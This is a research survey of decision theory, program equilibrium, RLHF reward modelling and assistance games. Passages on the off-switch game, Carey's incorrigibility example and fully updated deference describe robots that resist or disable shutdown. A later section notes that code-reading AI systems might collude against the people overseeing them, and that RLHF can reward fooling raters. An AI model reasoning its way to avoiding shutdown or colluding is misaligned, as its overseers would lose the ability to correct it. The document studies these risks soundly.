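The absent-minded driver is a problem from game theory that involves no predictor. A driver on a road with two identical exits can't remember, on reaching one, whether it is the first. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The driver can only choose one probability q of driving on at each exit, which has an expected value of 4q(1 − q) + q². The best q is 2/3, with an expected value of 4/3.

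Suppose the driver adopts this policy, arrives at an exit and updates. Every trip reaches the first exit and two thirds of trips reach the second, so the probability that this is the first is 3/5. A driver who recalculates the best q for the rest of the trip gets 1/3, but using q = 1/3 at every exit gives an expected payoff of only 1. Game theorists dispute whether this is the right way to update, but the dispute doesn't affect a UDT agent, because it doesn't update.

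UDT is optimal in principle because no policy has a higher expected utility under the prior than the one it chooses. This follows from the definition, as it did for AIXI's average reward.

### What the formula leaves open

U(w, π) is the hardest part to define. What a program outputs is a mathematical fact, so asking what would happen if it output something else is like asking what would follow if 7 were not prime. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a false statement. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* illustrates the problem with an agent that chooses between $5 and $10 by searching for proofs about the consequences. Suppose it finds a proof that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing. It then takes the $5, which makes the proved statement trivially true, because the agent never takes the $10. Löb's theorem shows that such a proof can exist, and it also explains how the code-reading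 agents described below cooperate.

The prior P(w) raises a different problem. It is easy to say what an agent should believe about a coin before the flip, but harder if the predictor instead uses the billionth digit of pi and the agent has already computed it. To be updateless, the agent would have to forget that digit, and it is unclear how much other mathematics it should forget as well. Abram Demski considered having the agent fix its policy after a limited amount of thinking. The agent would have to think long enough to avoid picking a foolish policy, but not so long that it learns the facts it is supposed to ignore.

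In Newcomb's problem, an agent can end up with less money because it has much more computing power than the predictor. One box holds $1,000, and another holds $1 million if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. If the agent is powerful enough to work out what the predictor did, it treats the contents of the second box as fixed and takes both boxes. Even a weak predictor can foresee this, so it leaves the second box empty, and the agent gets only $1,000.

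Demski and Vanessa Kosoy debated this case in the comments on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019). Kosoy doubted that the problem was fair, and joked about a "predictor" whose code is a single instruction to defect, with a code comment saying it defects because it knows you will. Demski agreed that an agent should ignore a predictor that is weak enough, but neither could say how weak it must be.

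Agents can also race to commit first. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who is known to have committed to going straight beats anyone who responds sensibly, but if both commit, they crash. The advantage goes to whoever commits first, so each has a reason to commit before thinking it through. Demski worried that an agent might make stupid commitments early and be stuck with them forever. Kosoy suggested that commitments should expire. Demski thought this would usually work, but not in these races.

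Demski has since defended an "open-minded" version of UDT. This agent revises its prior when it thinks of a possibility it had overlooked, but not when it merely observes something. If it met a coin-flipping predictor it had never imagined, it would ask what probabilities it should have given to heads and tails, and would still pay. This lets an agent abandon a policy it chose in ignorance. However, the proposal requires distinguishing between discovering a possibility and learning a fact, and that distinction is hard to draw in mathematics.

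By 2023, Dai thought that UDT had made decision theory harder. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists seven major problems, most of them "wide open". One is that UDT assumes an agent can read its own source code, which people can't do. Another is that UDT agents can do worse than causal decision theorists, who judge an action only by what it causes, when the two are mixed. Suppose 90% of a population are UDT agents and the rest are causal decision theorists. They meet in random pairs for a one-off prisoner's dilemma, and nobody can tell who is who. With the payoffs from the previous section's example, UDT agents who cooperate average 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points, more than the 1 point they would get if everyone defected. But the causal decision theorists defect and average 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6.

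Dai was no longer sure that UDT was even on the right track, and had mostly stopped working on decision theory.

### Functional decision theory and its critics

Dai also thought the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, had presented the work badly. In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published functional decision theory (FDT), a variant of UDT, and described it as a clear advance on existing theories. An FDT agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different output everywhere that anyone runs or predicts it. The agent therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperates with an exact copy of itself.

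The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) explains his objections. Suppose you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. FDT says to refuse, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, since the person making the choice is already being blackmailed.

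The example depends on a blackmailer that predicts people's responses extraordinarily well. If ruin costs $1 million and the blackmailer threatens only people it expects will pay, refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer misjudges fewer than about one person in a million. With a less accurate blackmailer, a UDT agent would pay too.

Schwarz also disputes the claim that FDT agents do better. Somebody might set out to punish them, for instance. In another example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, the man would probably not exist. He prefers a miserable life to none, so under FDT he should have children. A causal decision theorist in his position has no children and a better life. Schwarz adds that a designer who wants an agent to resist blackmail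 can simply give a causal decision theorist a sense of pride.

The commenter artifax replied that the cases where FDT does worse cannot arise if predictions are perfect, and are otherwise rarer than the cases where it does better. Schwarz had meant imperfect predictions, and agreed that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. But Schwarz thought it fairer to test each theory on a wide range of problems, however the agent came to face them. Another defender, dxu, argued that a person facing blackmail might be only a hypothetical person the blackmailer imagines while deciding whether to make the threat. Schwarz was certain of being real, and saw no argument that the hypothetical person mattered to a rational choice.

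This part of the dispute may never end, because Schwarz judges the choice while FDT's defenders judge the policy. Schwarz's formal objection better explains why so little mathematics has followed. FDT requires the agent to suppose something mathematically false, and Yudkowsky and Soares give no rule for working out what would then be true. Schwarz points out that the resulting beliefs may not obey the laws of probability. Until someone supplies a rule, nobody can calculate what FDT recommends in a new problem, let alone prove theorems about it.

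Kosoy thinks it is a mistake to study decisions separately from learning. If an agent faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly, any standard reinforcement learning algorithm will learn to take one box, because that earns more money. In a harder test, a predictor sends a homeowner a letter demanding money only if either the house has termites or the owner will pay, but not both. Owners who pay after getting the letter therefore never have termites, although paying does nothing to prevent them.

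Kosoy's agent uses hypotheses that describe only part of the world, and looks for the best payoff it can guarantee. Suppose termites cost $1 million and infest 1% of houses. Under one hypothesis, this rate stays the same whatever the owner does, so the agent can hold its average loss to $10,000 by refusing to pay. A rival hypothesis, that paying keeps termites away, fits every observation, but under it the agent can guarantee nothing better than a loss of $1 million, because the letter may never come. The agent therefore learns to refuse. Kosoy and Alexander Appel later developed the idea into infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning with incomplete hypotheses. The theory did not originally cover the counterfactual mugging, because no agent can learn from experience what would have happened had the coin landed the other way. Kosoy was not convinced that a good agent needs to solve that problem.

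### Programs that cooperate by proof

A cruder approach avoids asking what would follow if a program output something else. It considers only what one program can prove about another.

Economists began studying games between programs that read each other's source code in the 1980s. R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described a program, now known as CliqueBot, that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma only if the opponent's code is identical to its own. Moshe Tennenholtz reproduced the result in 2004 and named the general idea program equilibrium, meaning a pair of programs where neither player would gain by submitting a different one. Two CliqueBots are in equilibrium, but adding a comment to one program's code makes both defect.

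*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a more flexible program called FairBot. It searches for a proof in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard system of axioms for arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. As long as PA proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates.

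When two FairBots play each other, both searches succeed, even though each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other's. Vladimir Slepnev first showed this in an unpublished draft. The proof uses Löb's theorem. Löb showed in 1955 that PA proves "if X is provable, then X is true" only when it can prove X itself. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and let B be the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

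1. By the second program's code, if A is provable, then B is true. By the first program's code, if B is provable, then A is true.
2. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each. So if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true.
3. PA can establish step 2 just by examining the two programs. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves "A and B".
4. Each FairBot finds its proof and cooperates.

The programs cooperate because they search for proofs of cooperation, though mutual defection would have been equally consistent. The argument depends only on what the programs do, so they can be written in different programming languages and even use different axioms.

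FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates and that FairBot could safely exploit. Barasz and colleagues count this as a mistake, because we owe nothing to many things that behave like CooperateBot, such as a cold virus. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. PrudentBot looks for this second proof in a stronger system, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. It needs the stronger system because proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot requires proving that FairBot's search fails, and PA can't rule out that PA itself would prove a falsehood. The table gives the points each program on the left earns.

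| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against everything in the table, but no program is optimal in general, because for any program X there could be an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X. Barasz and colleagues looked for a weaker criterion that would single out a best program, but they found an obstacle each time and left the question open. For example, TrollBot cooperates only with programs that it can prove cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot, which defects against DefectBot.

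### Shorter proofs, and simulation instead of proof

The original FairBot searches through infinitely many proofs. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, studied a version that gives up after checking all proofs of up to k characters. Critch had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two copies of this version would do, and all of them answered incorrectly at first. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length shows that the copies cooperate once k is large enough. The result also covers programs that are not copies, provided that each cooperates when it finds a short enough proof that the other will cooperate.

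Nobody knows how large k has to be. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, poses this as an open problem for mathematicians and suggests starting with a table of the smallest k that works for particular pairs of programs. A program that checks every possible proof would be impractical even for a modest k, since the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length.

In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) called the bounded FairBot DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and defined CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Although CUPOD cooperates by default, two copies of it defect against each other, because the same theorem guarantees a proof of defection. They left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD.

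*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled the outcome of DUPOC against CUPOD for a specific proof system. In that system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The swap also turns each program into the other, which gives the same match with roles and moves exchanged, so the two programs must make opposite moves. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CUPOD cooperates. Language models wrote most of the paper's 159,000 lines of computer-checked proof.

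The outcomes of some other match-ups are unknown because they depend on whether a program can prove that another program's search failed. Such a proof may be longer than the search limit allows, and how much longer is an unsolved problem in logic. Duclaux and colleagues therefore ran their main analysis under one assumption about these cases and repeated it under the other. They simulated populations of eight kinds of program, in which the more successful kinds became more common. Every population ended in full cooperation under the main assumption, and 96% did under the other.

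Simulation is an alternative to proof, but two programs that simulate each other may never stop. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) avoids this with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. Jessica Taylor had earlier sketched a similar program using a reflective oracle. If ε is 5%, a chain of two such programs simulating each other involves 20 runs on average. The last program in the chain always cooperates and each earlier one copies it, so both players cooperate. DefectBot can exploit the program 5% of the time, but it averages only 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 points, compared with the 3 it would get by cooperating. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, and shows how to convert other repeated-game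 strategies in the same way.

This method works on programs too complicated to prove anything about, such as large neural networks. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that the simulating program and FairBot cooperate with each other. Three players create a problem, because each program has to simulate two others and the number of simulations can grow without end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this for programs that share a source of random numbers. Such programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. Without shared randomness, they can sustain only some of these outcomes.

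### Language models as readers of code

Early attempts to play these games with ordinary programs went badly. Glass (2026) recounts in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that the top three entries in a 2013 LessWrong tournament ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Language models can now read an opponent's code.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names and comments were removed, and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled. Models have improved a lot since then.

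They also had the model Kimi K2 write programs for repeated games and revise them after seeing the opponent's last program. They told some agents to avoid deception and others to use it. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of either kind could be stable. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, agents told only to maximise their score took over. The programs soon stopped inspecting their opponents' code and responded to past moves instead. This is weak evidence for program equilibrium, because each match lasted ten rounds and simple reciprocity works in a repeated game without code-reading.

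*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' programs. In Glass, strategies are short documents instead of programs. A language model reads two of them and decides whether the first player shares $60 equally with the second or keeps it. Each player's utility is the logarithm of one plus the money received, so sharing lowers the first player's utility by 0.68 and raises the second's by 3.43. A strategy therefore still gains if it has to share five times to get another to share with it once. The three best of the nine strategies were all conditional. The winner, Mirror, is essentially a prose version of FairBot and shares with anyone who would share with it.

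When Mirror meets Mirror, sharing and taking are both consistent, and no theorem determines which one results. The language model chose sharing based on its reading of what the strategy's author intended. Across the tournament, two other models made the same decisions as it did 97.5% and 96.3% of the time. This method replaces a guarantee with a judgement on which models usually agree, but it works on any strategy that someone can describe.

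Glass's documents and exchanged source code are not very realistic models of AI systems, which can seldom see exactly how another system works. Duclaux and colleagues therefore also studied programs with partial information about each other. They proved that if each player can change its program's move without the other noticing, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. In their experiments, more information generally led to more cooperation. They present this as a risk, because some safety methods rely on AI systems to check or argue against one another, and systems that cooperate too well could collude against the people in charge.

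### Do new problems count?

More has been built on the code-reading agents than on UDT. Researchers have since proved new theorems about FairBot, replaced it with versions that always finish running, combined its test with others, and run experiments on related strategies. Nobody seems to have deployed such an agent, though. UDT has led to FDT and the open-minded version, but to few theorems and no algorithm that anyone can run on a new problem.

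UDT has mainly produced research problems. A problem counts as something built on a formalism if people can tell when they have solved it. The question of what DUPOC does against CUPOD met this test, and took four years to settle. Some of UDT's problems are almost as clear, such as how to stop an agent from reasoning itself into passing up the $10. But Kosoy and Demski could not agree on whether a good agent should pay in the counterfactual mugging or how it should treat a weak predictor, so no answer could satisfy them both. It is even less clear what would count as solving other problems on Dai's list, such as where people's preferences about copies of themselves should come from.

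UDT deserves some credit for FairBot. Barasz and colleagues say that alternatives to standard decision theory inspired their work, and LaVictoire, announcing *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, traces it to discussions of decision theory on LessWrong. The proof uses Löb's theorem and two programs that can read each other's code, but nothing from UDT. Still, it was people debating UDT who combined the two, although economists had studied such programs since the 1980s and Löb's theorem is older than that.

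## Why did reward learning build on a rough model of human choice?

AIXI and updateless decision theory both take the agent's goal as given. But nobody can write a formula for most of what people want from an AI system, such as a helpful answer or a tidy kitchen. Reward learning tries to infer the goal from what people do or say. The assistance game, a formalism from 2016, treats a person and a machine as partners and defines the best way for both to act. The reward model of 2017 uses only a rough formula for how people choose between two options, but it became a standard part of training chatbots, while the assistance game did not.

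### A formula for choosing between two options

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula in 1952. It gives each option a hidden score r and assumes that a person prefers A to B with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

This is the logistic function of the difference in scores. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Elo ratings in chess work in a similar way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. Only differences matter, so adding 10 to every score leaves the probabilities the same.

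Fitting the scores to data is easy. The loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If the model gives A a 73% chance, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total loss, and the unexpected answer has almost three times as much effect on them as the expected one.

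Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used a neural network to produce the scores, so that it could score behaviour nobody had compared. Three processes ran at the same time:

1. An agent acted in a simulated world, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trained it to get as much predicted reward as possible.
2. People watched pairs of clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picked the one they preferred.
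3. Further training adjusted the network so that its total reward for each clip predicted those choices.

In the main tests, the raters were mostly contractors given a one- or two-sentence description of the task, and they took three to five seconds per pair. With 700 comparisons per task, agents in eight simulated robotics tasks came close to agents trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. The agent did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on a driving game but never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. With 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, the method also trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task that had no reward function.

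The learned reward is a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for what people want, and an agent can exploit its errors. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, some agents playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so rallies went on forever. Collecting new comparisons throughout training fixed this.

Christiano and colleagues also had to amend the formula. If two clips differ by 10 in reward, the formula implies that a rater will pick the worse one about once in 22,000 comparisons. People make mistakes far more often, and a single mistake would produce a loss of 10. The researchers therefore assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which reduces that loss to 3.

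Moving from robots to language models required little new theory. A prompt with two possible answers replaces the pair of clips, and the network takes the prompt and one answer and returns a number. This method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls it the dominant technique for correcting what a language model picks up from its raw training text, and describes its simplest form in four steps: workers judge a model's outputs, the developer combines their judgements, a reward model learns from these to score outputs, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to score higher. Developers usually add a KL penalty for straying from the original model. A later method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and the reinforcement learning.

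### What the formula gets wrong about people

The formula makes preferences too consistent. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, it implies that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. It also rules out a group favouring A over B, B over C and C over A, although real groups sometimes do.

It also assumes that every rater has the same preferences, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. Suppose 60% of raters always want short answers and 40% always want long ones. The fitted scores differ by 0.41, the same as if every rater slightly preferred short answers. A model trained hard on those scores will give everyone short answers.

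Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, looked for this kind of loss in Malaysia. They asked 20 people to mark answers as acceptable or not, with three raters and three answers for each of 107 prompts. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were acceptable to a majority. The paper gives the example of Malaysia's independence, which could be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when it joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A system that keeps only the most popular answer discards one of these dates.

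The 79% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The raters accepted 65% of all answers, and accepting that share at random would still have given about 80% of prompts two or more majority-approved answers. The raters' written reasons are better evidence that the rejected answers reflected real points of view. The study also didn't train a reward model. Two answers that people choose equally often get equal scores under Bradley-Terry, so most of the narrowing would come from later training towards the highest score.

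Some ratings may not express a preference at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compare raters to the survey respondents Philip Converse studied in 1964, many of whom gave unrelated answers to the same political question months apart. Removing the least consistent raters from two datasets reversed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by 13 points on a 100-point scale. They found that the inconsistency was biased in one direction, so collecting more ratings would not average it out. They still think many comparisons are sound, especially when one answer is clearly better, and don't want developers to abandon RLHF.

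### Why some assumption about people is unavoidable

A better formula would help with some of these problems, but no amount of data would be enough to determine which formula is right. Someone who loses a game of chess may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that observing behavior isn't enough to distinguish between such explanations.

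One formal model describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). For any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and produces π anyway, so the person's behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation, as Solomonoff's prior does. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here, because some absurd explanations are among the simplest:

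- The person wants nothing, and their planner always produces π.
- The person wants to take exactly the actions they take, and their planner picks whatever has the highest immediate reward.
- The person hates exactly the actions they take, and their planner picks whatever has the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these is barely longer than a description of the behaviour. A sensible account of somebody's goals and biases is longer. Worse, reversing both the reward function and the planner in a sensible account gives another account of almost the same length, which produces the same behaviour from the opposite goal. As with AIXI's prior, the argument assumes a reasonable programming language for measuring length, and nobody has a good definition of one.

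Anyone who infers goals from behaviour has to assume something about how people choose. If a rater picks A over B 73% of the time, A might be better by 1, or it might be worse by 1 and the rater might tend to pick the worse option. The data alone can't rule out the second reading, but Bradley-Terry does by assuming that raters pick the better option more often. That assumption may still be inaccurate, but a more principled theory would need another one in its place.

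### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined a more principled theory, now usually called the assistance game. In earlier work on inverse reinforcement learning, a machine inferred an expert's reward function by watching the expert. A robot that adopted this function after watching its owner get coffee each morning would try to get coffee for itself, whereas in an assistance game its goal is for the owner to get the coffee.

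The game has a set of states, a set of actions for the human and another for the robot, and probabilities for what happens after each pair of actions. It also has a set of possible goals θ, a prior over them, a discount factor, and a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) that depends on the state, both actions and the goal. Only the human sees θ. The players see each other's actions and receive the same reward. The solution is the pair of policies with the highest expected total reward, so it is optimal in principle for a human and a robot who can agree on their policies in advance.

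In one example, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and every θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. A human who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers a preference for staples and makes 90 more, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, they are worth only 1, but the robot infers that the human values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as though nobody is watching, but here the human does better by choosing items that teach the robot what they value.

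The assistance game also gives a robot a reason to let people turn it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that has a plan but doesn't know how valuable the plan is to the human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose the plan has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20.

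| Robot's choice | If the plan is good | If the plan is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, with a human who never errs | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Wait, with a human who errs 10% of the time | 9 | −2 | 6.8 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better when the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. The human's decision gives the robot information about what the human wants.

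The robot's incentive to wait for the human shrinks as the robot becomes more certain or the human less reliable. In the example, the robot waits as long as the human errs less than a third of the time. If it becomes 98% sure that the plan is good, it waits only if the human errs less than about 4% of the time. We sometimes want robots to defer less, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. In the model of human error, the human allows a plan worth U with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, applied to a choice between the plan and doing nothing.

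Several later papers build on the off-switch game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves it for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study a human with limited rationality and again find that the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's utility. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the problem to many steps, with the original as a special case. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), however, finds that if the human and the robot have different information, the robot may have reason to disable the switch even when the human is perfectly rational. For example, the robot might know that an alarming message on the human's screen is a false alarm.

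### Can uncertainty keep a machine correctable?

The off-switch theorem assumes that the robot's prior and its model of the reward are correct. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asked what happens if a programmer makes a mistake. In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on the human's goal. There is a 10% chance that the robot's code contains a sign error which turns the −50 into 54. A robot with the error takes the risky action whatever the human orders, even an order to shut down. The human therefore loses 50 in 5% of cases, and this average loss of 2.5 outweighs anything the human can gain in the others.

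If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown order, the human has a strategy worth 0.9. Even then, a faulty robot will avoid the button if it finds a way to. Carey concludes that a shutdown button should depend on one small, carefully checked piece of code rather than on the whole prior, because the button is meant for when everything else has gone wrong.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection, described in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, applies even if the robot has no bugs. Suppose a robot sees people reaching for its off switch and is left with two equally likely ideas of what they want. If it pursues one, it achieves 100 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, for an average of 50. If people could achieve 60 without it, the robot should let them switch it off. But it could instead avoid being switched off, study people until it knows which idea is right, and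 then achieve nearly 100. Because it can foresee that it will finish learning, it has a reason to resist now. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer, and if neither idea was what people wanted, it will confidently pursue the wrong goal.

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote both 2016 papers, replied in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) that the robot reaches this point only if its prior gives zero probability to what people really want, which a designer should never allow. If the nearest goal in the prior were off by 0.1%, he argued, people would still get at least 99.9% of what they could have had, probably far more than they would achieve alone. He added that "keep observing" is also a plan, so the robot should ask permission for it unless the plan is certain to be harmless.

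Yudkowsky replied that any learning rule anyone can state today would settle on something far from human values. The robot stops learning when more evidence isn't worth gathering, which can happen well before it is certain. A rule that did find the right values would produce a machine that nobody needs to switch off. In Yudkowsky's view, uncertainty therefore gives no protection when the rule is wrong, which is when people need the switch.

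Armstrong and Mindermann's proof partly supports Yudkowsky. A robot can't learn how people err just by watching them, so a wrong assumption about their errors can persist no matter how much data the robot gets. But the proof doesn't show that the wrong assumptions designers would actually make lead to disaster, and Russell's 99.9% argument still applies if the resulting error is small.

Neither objection is a reason to prefer the reward model of 2017. Ordinary RLHF trains a chatbot to maximise a single learned score and doesn't account for the chance that the score is wrong. It can also reward the chatbot for fooling its raters, whereas the reward in an assistance game depends on what the person really wants.

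### From ten goals to 10⁴⁰⁰

The main obstacle to using assistance games was computation. The robot has to plan over its own future beliefs as well as states of the world, because each action affects what it will learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the robot only needs to track the current state and the probability it assigns to each goal. This makes the problem exponentially easier than a general game of its kind, but still impractical beyond small cases. For years, researchers studied examples with about ten possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones in a small grid.

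In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger game, in which a person builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Each correct block placed or removed earns 1 point, and each mistake loses 1.

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, failed at this. It had to learn at the same time to guess the plan and to act on its guess, from a very noisy reward. Early in training, most blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero, which extends the AlphaZero method that mastered chess and Go, separates the two tasks. One part of its neural network predicts which block belongs in each position, another predicts what the person will do next, and a tree search uses both predictions to choose an action. In the same test, the best PPO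 assistant built 7% of the house and AssistanceZero built 27%.

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistants with a more realistic simulated person, and with real people, who rated how helpful each assistant was.

| Assistant | Actions the simulated person needed | Share of the house the assistant built | Real people's rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | | |
| Trained to imitate an expert helper | 241 | 3% | 1.7 |
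| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Expert human | | | 4.0 |

AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. After a person removed one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the others itself.

Laidlaw and colleagues got this far by giving up on the optimal pair of policies. Their assistant learns to work with one fixed model of the human, and it estimates probabilities over houses with a neural network instead of computing them exactly. They did not compare it with full RLHF because raters find it hard to judge a single action, such as a step to the left. They propose treating a conversation with a chatbot as an assistance game, but leave this to future work.

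The choice of human model mattered a great deal. Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight, using recordings of five people. One was close to "noisily rational", meaning that better actions are exponentially more likely. This applies the Bradley-Terry idea to whole sequences of actions. The model predicted people's moves very badly, with an error score of about 12, compared with about 2 for models that imitated the recordings. A rule that works tolerably for choices between two clips can therefore predict poorly how someone builds a house.

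Solving assistance games exactly is still hard in general. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, found a class of games that a robot can solve exactly because one human action is enough to reveal the goal. They also show that a robot can go wrong if it assumes that people act as though it weren't there. In their example, a person and a robot build one of two block shapes, and the person wants the first. Placing a block at the side is the only efficient move for the first shape and one of two efficient moves for the second, so seeing that move only doubles the odds of the first shape. A robot that starts out 30% confident in the first shape ends up at 46% and builds the second, and nothing the person does can stop it. A robot that treats the move as a deliberate signal builds the first shape.

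### What people could attach to the reward model

Researchers can fit the reward model to comparisons from any source, and any reinforcement learning algorithm can use the number it returns. Christiano and colleagues used one algorithm for Atari games and another for robots without changing how they fitted the reward. This meant that people could improve the algorithm or the data on raters separately, without needing to know about both.

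Repairs to the formula could also be small. Adding the 10% error rate changed one line. Another common repair gives each rater a reliability β, which makes the probability 1 / (1 + e^(−βd)). A rater with β near 0 answers almost at random, and one with a high β nearly always picks the option with the higher score. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates the raters' reliability and the correct labels together, then uses both in training. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark that tests preference learning on simulated raters who are irrational in various ways, fits the reward with Christiano's equation and leaves accounting for the irrationality in the fitting to later work. In an assistance game, by contrast, the model of the human is part of the planning problem, so changing it means solving the game again. Laidlaw and colleagues had to train a separate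 assistant for each of their eight models of the human.

A reward model's mistakes are also easier to find, because a developer can hold back some comparisons and count how often the model predicts them correctly. This doesn't show whether the raters' choices reflect what they want, but it gives teams a number to compare. There is no equally simple test of whether a robot has inferred a real person's goal, because nobody else can see that goal.

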